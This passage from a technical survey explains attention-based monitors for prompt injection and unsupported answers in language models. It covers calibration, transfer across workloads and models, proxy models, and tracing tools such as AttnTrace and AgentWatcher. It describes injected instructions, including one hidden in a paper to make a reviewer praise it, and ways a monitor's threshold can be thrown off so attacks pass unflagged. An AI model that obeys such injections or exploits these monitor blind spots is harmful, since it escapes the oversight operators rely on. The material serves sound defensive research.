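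When a workload mixes short and long texts, length also distorts the ranking. In the example, a harmless 1,000-token document has a focus score of 0.23, so it looks more suspicious than a short prompt whose score an attack has reduced to 0.30. No single threshold can classify both correctly, but separate thresholds for short and long inputs could.

Kawasaki and Lee plotted the focus score against prompt length for Llama-3-8B. The AgentDojo prompts were much longer than those in deepset, and the scores of harmless and attacked prompts largely overlapped. Kawasaki and Lee did not test the same prompts at different lengths, so the structure of the tool results may matter as much as the length.

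Length may also account for part of the AUROC of 0.89 on LLMail-Inject. That dataset contains only attacks, so Kawasaki and Lee had GPT-4o-mini remove the injection from each email to produce a harmless version. The harmless emails are therefore generally shorter, sometimes only a few words long, and shorter data raises the focus score whether or not the monitor reacts to injections.

### Heads that shift the other way

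Attention Tracker selects only heads whose focus score falls under attack, but on AgentDojo many heads' scores rose. Kawasaki and Lee examined the weights that AttnDA learned for Qwen2-1.5B, where a positive weight means that the head's focus score rises under attack. On AgentDojo, 41.7% of heads had positive weights, and they accounted for 27.1% of the total squared weight, compared with at most 3.6% on the other datasets.

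Suppose an attack lowers one head's focus score from 0.60 to 0.40 and raises another's from 0.30 to 0.40. A plain average falls only from 0.45 to 0.40 because the changes partly cancel. Attention Tracker would exclude the second head and lose its information. If the heads are equally noisy, AttnDA weights them in the proportion −2 to 1. Its score then rises from −0.90 for the harmless prompt (−2 × 0.60 + 0.30) to −0.40 for the attacked one (−2 × 0.40 + 0.40), and both heads contribute to the rise. This may explain why AttnDA scored 0.88 on AgentDojo with this model while Attention Tracker scored 0.44, although both had used AgentDojo samples for training.

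The agent tasks seem to involve different heads from the other data, which would help explain the poor transfer. Kawasaki and Lee compared the full lists of weights from different datasets using cosine similarity, which is 1 when two lists are proportional and 0 when they are unrelated. The AgentDojo weights had a similarity of only 0.06 to 0.17 with those from other data, including the synthetic sentences. Two sets of weights from resampled AgentDojo data had a similarity of 0.80, so noise alone probably doesn't account for the difference. But this analysis covers one small model, and the weights for about a quarter of its heads did not reliably keep the same sign when the researchers resampled the data.

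### Unsupported answers in different domains

Monitors for unsupported answers have a similar problem. Volodichev and colleagues fed Qwen3-8B existing answers from six sources, including medical questions, financial questions and questions that require arithmetic on a passage. They adjusted each detector on one source, using about 150 labelled answers, and tested it on all six.

Two detectors lost at most 0.01 in AUROC when moved to other sources: RAUQ, which needs no labels, and INTRYGUE, which combines the model's uncertainty with a measure of attention sinks in selected heads. A version of Lookback Lens fell by 0.15 to 0.51. This version averages the lookback ratios of at most ten heads instead of training a classifier on the ratios of all heads, so the result is weak evidence about the original.

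A detector could transfer well and still detect poorly. RAUQ, for example, had an average AUROC of only 0.66. INTRYGUE scored between 0.86 and 0.92 on HaluEval, a set of general questions, but between 0.38 and 0.41 on the arithmetic questions in DROP, where more often than not it ranked a supported answer as more suspicious than an unsupported one. Reversing the score would raise its AUROC to about 0.60 on DROP but lower it to between 0.08 and 0.14 on HaluEval. On the financial questions in FinanceBench, no detector exceeded 0.53.

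Each source had only 138 to 166 test answers, and a typical result is uncertain by about 0.09 in either direction. Like Kawasaki and Lee, Volodichev and colleagues measured ranking in this test, with a single model. They also warn that users must calibrate the scores before reading them as probabilities of error.

### From one model family to another

None of these studies applies an attention-weight threshold from one model family unchanged to another and reports the error rates. The failures of models B and C are therefore inferred where they involve different families, but tests on different workloads have shown the same kinds of failure within one model.

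Nothing in training fixes the average share of attention that a head gives to the instruction, and monitors use different heads in different models. Prompt formats also differ. Hung and colleagues put the instruction in the system prompt for four of their models, but for Gemma-2 they put the instruction and data together in the user's message. On the same AgentDojo prompts, AUROC ranged from 0.39 for Qwen to 0.83 for Gemma, which shows that attacks affect the models' attention differently. If the direction of the shift can differ between models, the level of attention before an attack probably can too.

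One threshold might suit several models on simple prompts. By default, Attention Tracker selects a head only if its mean scores on clean and attacked sentences are at least eight standard deviations apart, assuming equal spread, compared with four in the three-model example. This wider gap leaves more room for a threshold on prompts like those Hung and colleagues used to select heads, but it may disappear on harder prompts.

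Zou and colleagues report error rates for PIShield on three models, Llama-3.1-8B, Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen3-4B. By default, PIShield raises an alarm when the estimated probability of an attack exceeds 0.5. False alarms stayed at or below 5% and missed attacks at or below 15% on every dataset. But each model had its own classifier, trained to convert that model's hidden states into a probability, so reusing the 0.5 cutoff is quite different from reusing a cutoff of 0.484 on a raw focus score. The results suggest that a common threshold can work if the operator recalibrates the score for each model.

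### Recalibration with harmless samples

The simplest way to recalibrate is to collect harmless requests from the new model and workload, compute their focus scores and set the threshold by rank. Suppose an operator has m such scores and uses the lowest one as the threshold. If the next harmless request comes from the same distribution, it is equally likely to take any of the m + 1 positions in the ranking. Its chance of scoring below all the others, and so causing a false alarm, is

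1 / (m + 1)

Setting the threshold at the k-th lowest score among m harmless samples gives a false-alarm rate of k/(m + 1), so a rate of 1% requires at least 99 samples and 0.1% requires at least 999. This method doesn't assume that the scores are normally distributed.

By this formula, the 30 clean sentences that Attention Tracker uses to select heads could support a rate no lower than 3.2%, and InjecAgent's 16 harmless samples no lower than 5.9%. The 30 sentences would also be a poor choice for setting a threshold, because the operator has already picked the heads that best separate them from attacks, and because they don't resemble real requests.

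The rate of 1% is an average over all the samples the operator might have drawn. With only 99 samples, there is a 14% chance that the true false-alarm rate exceeds 2%. With 999 samples and the tenth-lowest score as the threshold, the expected rate is still 1%, but the chance that it exceeds 2% is about 0.5%. The samples must also be independent. Ninety-nine steps from one agent session share most of their text, so they count as far fewer than 99 independent samples.

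A single attack among the supposedly harmless samples can ruin a small calibration set. If one of model A's 99 samples contains an injection and scores 0.40, the threshold drops to 0.40 or lower, and the monitor detects at most half of the attacks. In the larger set, one such sample would only base the threshold on the ninth-lowest harmless score instead of the tenth-lowest.

A single threshold can also fail when workloads are mixed. Suppose half of the requests are short and follow model A's score distribution, while the other half are long and follow model B's. A joint threshold for 1% false alarms would be about 0.347, which would flag 2% of the long harmless requests and almost none of the short ones. It would detect only 14% of attacks in short requests. Separate thresholds of 0.484 for short requests and 0.334 for long ones would detect 95% of attacks in each group, but each group would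 need its own 99 samples.

### Measuring detection

Harmless samples determine only the false-alarm rate. If the distraction effect disappeared in a new model, attacked and harmless prompts would have the same scores, and a threshold with 1% false alarms would detect 1% of attacks. The operator would see the expected number of alarms and might think the monitor worked. Harmless samples also wouldn't reveal a reversed score, like INTRYGUE's on the arithmetic questions.

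An operator has to measure detection on labelled bad cases. For prompt injection, they can insert known attacks into ordinary requests. Unsupported answers take more work because someone has to mark the errors. A monitor that misses about 3% of attacks would still catch all 100 in a test of 100 about 5% of the time, so a perfect score doesn't rule out a miss rate that high. The evidence is much weaker if all 100 attacks are variants of the same injection, since real attackers can use others.

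A stricter false-alarm rate also reduces detection. For model A, lowering the rate from 1% to 0.1% moves the threshold from 0.484 to about 0.445 and reduces detection from 95% to 82%. An operator can't sensibly choose a false-alarm rate without labelled attacks.

### Changes that require a new calibration

Small shifts in the scores can make a threshold unreliable. At a threshold of 0.484, an update that lowers all of model A's focus scores by 0.05 increases the false-alarm rate from 1% to 9%, while one that raises them by 0.05 reduces detection from 95% to 75%. An operator should therefore recheck the threshold even when a fine-tuned model keeps its parent's heads.

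Quantisation, which stores a model's parameters with fewer bits to save memory, can have the same effect because it slightly changes the queries and keys. Suppose the rounding lowers the attention scores of the instruction tokens by 0.2 relative to those of the data. For a prompt with a focus score of 0.60, the ratio of instruction to data attention falls from 1.5 to 1.5 × e^(−0.2) = 1.23, and the focus score falls to 0.55, which is the shift that raises false alarms to 9%. The rounding errors may mostly cancel out, which the operator can check by running the same calibration requests through both versions of the model.

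A new system prompt matters most if the monitor counts it as part of the instruction. Suppose an attacked prompt has exponentials that add up to 12 for the instruction and 28 for the data, so its focus score is 0.30. Adding a long system prompt that contributes another 30 raises the score to 42/70 = 0.60, which is above the threshold of 0.484, so the monitor misses the attack. Leaving the system prompt out of the ratio avoids this direct effect, but the new text may still change how the model divides its attention between the instruction and the data.

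Longer inputs also require recalibrating the threshold, for instance when a service that used to process emails starts to accept whole reports. This can happen without any change by the operator if users begin to upload longer files.

A monitor's code can also change its scores. Kawasaki and Lee found that the public code for Attention Tracker added a second beginning-of-text token for most of the models and miscounted the length of the instruction and data, so the monitor summed attention over slightly wrong stretches of text. After correcting both errors, they measured an AUROC of 0.92 for Llama-3-8B on deepset, compared with the 0.99 that Hung and colleagues reported. Their results for the other four models matched. The correction may or may not explain the difference, but anyone who applies it to a running monitor should recalibrate.

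Between calibrations, an operator can watch the share of requests that the monitor flags. If attacks are rare, this share should stay close to the chosen false-alarm rate. At a rate of 1%, a thousand requests should produce about ten alarms, so either 90 alarms or none would suggest that the scores have shifted. A real wave of attacks would also raise the number, so someone would have to read a few of the flagged requests to tell which had happened. This check can't detect a change that affects only the scores of attacked prompts, so the operator still needs to repeat the test with labelled attacks.

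## Using a second, open model when the target cannot be inspected

A customer who cannot read a hosted model's attention weights can run an open model, called a proxy model, on their own hardware and read its attention weights as it processes the same text. Volodichev and colleagues give the proxy the supplied documents, the question and the target's finished answer, and it processes all three in a single pass, as in prefill. While the proxy processes the answer, software collects its attention statistics and hidden states, and a small classifier turns them into a score. The proxy generates no text and its parameters stay fixed, so only the classifier needs training on labelled answers.

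### What a proxy can and cannot observe

A proxy can help determine whether the documents support an answer, because that depends only on text the proxy also has. It cannot show what the target attended to while writing the answer.

Suppose a document gives a company's founding year as 1998, and the target answers "1998" from memory without attending to the document. The target's lookback ratio might be low and cause a false alarm. A proxy can match the answer to the year in the document and classify it as supported, which is correct for a customer who wants to catch unsupported claims.

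Prompt injection is different because a focus score is meant to reflect the target's own attention. If the proxy's focus score falls to 0.30 on a prompt where the target's stays at 0.75, the prompt has distracted the proxy but not the target. The reverse can also happen, in which case the monitor misses a successful attack.

### Detecting unsupported answers with small Qwen3 models

Volodichev and colleagues tested proxies with 0.6, 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters on three benchmarks: RAGTruth QA, the question-answering part of RAGTruth; HaluBench, which combines the six sources they used to test transfer between domains; and TRIVIA+, a newer collection of questions with documents. For each benchmark and proxy, they trained a logistic regression on labelled answers and chose its threshold on separate validation data.

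They measured performance with F1, which combines missed cases and false alarms at one threshold:

F1 = 2 × correct alarms / (2 × correct alarms + false alarms + missed cases)

The HaluBench test has 904 answers, of which 409 are unsupported. A monitor that flagged all 904 would have an F1 score of 818/(818 + 495) = 0.62, so a useful monitor has to score clearly higher.

The table compares a classifier that uses only hidden states from one middle layer with one that also uses attention sinks. For each head, the sink features are the highest average attention weights that any tokens receive from the answer. Volodichev and colleagues also prompted nine language models with 4 to 9 billion parameters to judge the answers. The last row shows the best of these, which was Qwen3.5-9B on all three benchmarks.

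| Proxy | RAGTruth QA, hidden states | RAGTruth QA, with sinks | HaluBench, hidden states | HaluBench, with sinks | TRIVIA+, hidden states | TRIVIA+, with sinks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 0.557 | 0.601 | 0.697 | 0.724 | 0.627 | 0.636 |
| 1.7B | 0.559 | 0.529 | 0.734 | 0.746 | 0.638 | 0.640 |
| 4B | 0.566 | 0.566 | 0.742 | 0.776 | 0.634 | 0.674 |
| 8B | 0.557 | 0.594 | 0.742 | 0.791 | 0.670 | 0.671 |
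| Best judge | 0.623 | 0.623 | 0.755 | 0.755 | 0.655 | 0.655 |

Hidden states alone score nearly as well as hidden states combined with the sink features, averaging 0.644 against 0.662 over the 12 combinations of benchmark and proxy. The sink features alone average 0.655, slightly more than hidden states alone, but they come from every layer, while the hidden states come from just one.

With hidden states alone, the 4B proxy scores below the best judge on all three benchmarks. Adding the sink features from attention gives a small gain, but enough to beat the judge by about 0.02 on both HaluBench and TRIVIA+. Volodichev and colleagues do not report a significance test for this lead. They also trained the proxies' classifiers on 2,263 to 4,206 labelled answers from the same benchmark, whereas the judges had at most eight examples in their prompts. They did not test larger judges, which a customer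 could also use.

On RAGTruth QA, only the smallest proxy beat the judge on F1. It scored 0.637 when the classifier combined hidden states with seven simpler attention features, such as the entropy and the largest weight in each row. But the judge ranked the answers better, with an AUROC of 0.909 against the proxy's 0.871, so the proxy's higher F1 may be partly due to the thresholds used. The lookback ratio was among the 22 candidates for the simpler features, but the selection procedure dropped it.

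Adding attention features to other signals significantly improved F1 in six of the 12 combinations (all four on RAGTruth QA and two on HaluBench). Four of these improvements were over hidden states alone, and the other two were only over features based on the proxy's token probabilities. Adding the seven simple attention features to a classifier that already had both hidden states and token probabilities made no significant difference on any benchmark.

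Reading a small model's internals worked much better than prompting it to judge answers. When Volodichev and colleagues prompted the 0.6B model as a judge, its AUROC was 0.47 to 0.50, which is about chance. The classifier that used the same model's hidden states and sink features reached 0.80 to 0.87. A proxy can therefore provide useful signals even if it is too weak to judge answers when prompted.

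None of these detectors is accurate enough to block answers automatically. An F1 of 0.776 on HaluBench could mean, for example, that the monitor catches 327 of the 409 unsupported answers and wrongly flags 107 of the 495 supported ones, a false-alarm rate of 22%.

### Tests on unfamiliar documents

*Hallucination Detection via Activations of Open-Weight Proxy Analyzers* (Singh, Paudel and Roy, 2026) tests seven proxies from four model families, with 0.5 to 9 billion parameters. Its classifier combines attention, hidden states and other signals, including the score of an existing hallucination detector. On RAGTruth, the best version for each proxy had an AUROC between 0.81 and 0.84. The 0.5B model came within about one percentage point of the 9B model, so a small proxy may be enough for this kind of text.

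Performance fell to an AUROC of 0.73–0.77 on LLM-AggreFact, a collection that Singh and colleagues had kept out of training. Balanced accuracy was 67–70%, compared with 75% for MiniCheck-FT5, a specialised fact-checking model. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of unsupported answers caught and the share of supported answers passed.

Singh and colleagues attribute the gap to document length. They had cut the training documents to 1,200 characters, while those in LLM-AggreFact average about 3,000. Between six and nine of the 19 signals changed direction on the longer documents, so values that had indicated an unsupported answer now indicated a supported one. They expect training on longer documents to close most of the gap, but have not yet shown this. A proxy removes the need to inspect the target, but its statistics can still shift with text length, as Attention Tracker's focus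 scores seem to do.

### When the proxy and the target react differently to an injection

Language models differ in how often they follow injected instructions. In *AttnTrace*, Wang, Geng and colleagues (2025) inserted the same malicious instruction into long documents three times and asked several models a question about them. Llama-3.1-8B gave the attacker's answer 77% of the time, Claude Haiku 3 38% and Qwen-2-7B 86%.

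If all three models received the same prompts, Llama followed the injection while Claude ignored it in at least 39% of cases (77 − 38). Likewise, Qwen followed it while Llama ignored it in at least 9%. These figures measure behaviour, not attention, but they show how poorly one model's reaction can predict another's.

The choice of proxy would matter too. Given Attention Tracker's results on AgentDojo, Gemma would be a useful proxy, but a monitor using Qwen would tend to rate attacks as safer than harmless inputs.

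A proxy may raise an alarm for an injection that the target would have ignored. That alarm is useful to an operator who wants to know about every attempted injection, but it is a false alarm for one who wants to interrupt the agent only when an attack succeeds. A proxy that reads only the prompt is poorly suited to the second purpose, because the prompt alone does not show how the target will respond.

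### Tracing a bad answer to its source

AttnTrace avoids part of this problem by also giving the proxy the target's output. It helps investigate an answer that someone already knows is bad, but it does not detect bad answers. For example, Wang and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini review a scientific paper containing a hidden instruction to praise it, then used Llama-3.1-8B to look for the passage responsible.

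The method divides the context into passages, for instance of 100 words each. It gives Llama the instruction, the passages and the target's answer, then averages the attention from the answer to each token over all heads and layers. A passage's score is the mean attention to its five most-attended tokens, since much of the attention falls on a few tokens such as full stops. The method flags the five highest-scoring passages as suspect.

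Repeated injections make this harder because they split the attention weight among themselves. If five tokens have identical keys, they receive equal weights, so none can receive more than 1/5 = 0.20. AttnTrace therefore repeats the calculation 30 times, each time with a random 40% of the passages, and averages the results. Each sample contains, on average, two of five malicious passages, and with two present the limit rises to 0.50.

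The table gives results for the documents with three injected instructions. In every row, the attention weights come from Llama-3.1-8B.

| Target model | Malicious passages found | Attack success before removal | Attack success after removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 93% | 77% | 1% |
| GPT-5 | 92% | 60% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 91% | 51% | 0% |
| Claude Haiku 3.5 | 88% | 59% | 3% |

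Llama's attention was almost as useful for tracing the closed models' answers as for tracing its own, but the models may not have attended to the same tokens. The injected instruction spelled out the wrong answer, and Wang and colleagues counted an attack as successful only if that answer appeared in the output. A proxy that only found where the words came from would therefore identify the right passage. Tracing an action that doesn't repeat the attacker's words could be harder.

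The last column gives better evidence about the target because it comes from rerunning the target without the suspected passages. If the bad answer disappears, the removed passages probably caused it. A customer can therefore use a proxy to identify a possible cause, then confirm it by rerunning the target through ordinary API access.

AttnTrace takes about 20 seconds on an A100 for documents of about 11,000 words, which is acceptable for an investigation but slow for a live service. A single pass with plain averaging takes about two seconds, but it is less precise. In a test with five injected instructions, 77% of the passages returned by plain averaging were malicious, compared with 99% for AttnTrace.

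AttnTrace can also shorten the text that another detector reads. Wang and colleagues set Attention Tracker's threshold using a simple attack on long documents. Attention Tracker then missed 64% of successful attacks of that kind and flagged 13% of clean inputs. When it read only the three passages that AttnTrace ranked highest, it missed 21% and flagged 6%. This fits the earlier evidence that long inputs distort the focus score. However, the combined method can start only after the target model has answered.

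### Using attention to select text for a judge

*AgentWatcher*, from some of the same researchers, uses this kind of tracing to monitor agents. When the target proposes an action, Llama-3.1-8B reads the task, the external text and the action, and its attention weights determine which three 210-token stretches of text to examine. A fine-tuned Qwen3-4B then judges these stretches against written rules about what counts as an injection. It is instructed to report an injection even if the target ignored it, so the final decision does not require knowing what the target attended to.

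On AgentDojo, AgentWatcher reduced the success rate of one attack on closed models from 31% to 1% for GPT-4o, from 45% to 1% for GPT-4.1 mini and from 46% to 1% for Gemini 2.5 Flash. When there was no attack, the share of ordinary tasks that the agents completed fell by two to four percentage points with AgentWatcher.

Attention seems to contribute little to these results. In a test with GPT-4o-mini as the target, the judge received the whole context instead of text selected by attention, and the attack success rate was again 1%. The agent completed 70% of ordinary tasks, compared with 71% with selection. Selection helped more on some long documents. It reduced the success rate of one attack on a code-completion task from 10% to 3%, but on two summarisation tasks the same attack succeeded equally often with and without it.

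A check takes 8.2 seconds on an A100, mainly because the judge writes out its reasoning. *AgentWatcher* recommends checking only risky actions, such as running shell commands or using passwords. A service could accept that delay before a bank transfer, but probably not before every file an agent opens.

### Text that the proxy never receives

Even a capable proxy can misjudge an answer if it lacks some of the text the target had. Suppose a shop's system prompt allows returns within 30 days, but the company that runs the monitor can see only the customer's question and a product page. The target correctly answers "30 days", and the proxy finds no support for it. A business can give the proxy a system prompt it wrote itself, but not instructions that the provider adds or search results that the provider doesn't return.

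Hidden reasoning causes a similar problem. A target may work out a figure over several steps and give only the result. The proxy then has to connect that result to the documents without seeing the intermediate steps, and a small model may be unable to do so. Volodichev and colleagues warn that a small proxy may miss evidence available to a larger model. They have not tested proxies on answers that depend on hidden prompts or reasoning.

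The proxy also has to make its own pass over the text. A 0.6B proxy has about a fourteenth as many parameters as Qwen3-8B, so this pass can take fairly little compute, and it can run on a separate machine. But the proxy's context window must be long enough for all the text the target processed. If it is too short, someone has to choose extracts, and a supported answer will look unsupported if the extracts omit the relevant passage.

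### What happens when the target changes

With a proxy, an operator can replace the target without choosing new attention heads or modifying the new model's serving software. The operator can also choose a proxy with ordinary attention, such as Qwen3-8B, even if the target uses compressed tokens or linear-attention layers. The code that extracts attention weights then has to work for only one model.

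The proxy's classifier may still depend on the target's style. To test for this, Volodichev and colleagues trained a simple text classifier on the words of the answers, without the documents. It reached an AUROC of 0.73 on RAGTruth QA, where unsupported answers tend to be longer. On HaluBench it reached 0.84, which fell to 0.66 after the researchers removed most of the difference in answer length. A proxy's classifier could learn the same shortcut, and a new target that wrote longer answers might then cause more false alarms even if all its claims were supported.

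Neither proxy study shows how serious this problem is. RAGTruth contains answers from six models, including GPT-4 and three sizes of Llama 2, but Volodichev and colleagues did not test their classifier on a model left out of training. Singh and colleagues report separate results for each of the six and conclude that their method is not biased towards any of them. However, their processed data did not record which model wrote which answer, so they divided the answers into artificial groups, and the results can't show whether the method transfers to a new target.

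An operator who changes the target should therefore recalibrate the monitor on the new model's answers. This is less work than rebuilding a monitor inside the new model, and the fixed proxy makes problems easier to diagnose. If the share of flagged answers doubles while the proxy, its classifier and the threshold stay the same, then the target's answers or the users' requests must have changed. With a monitor inside the target, a change in the model's attention could produce the same increase even if its answers were no worse.
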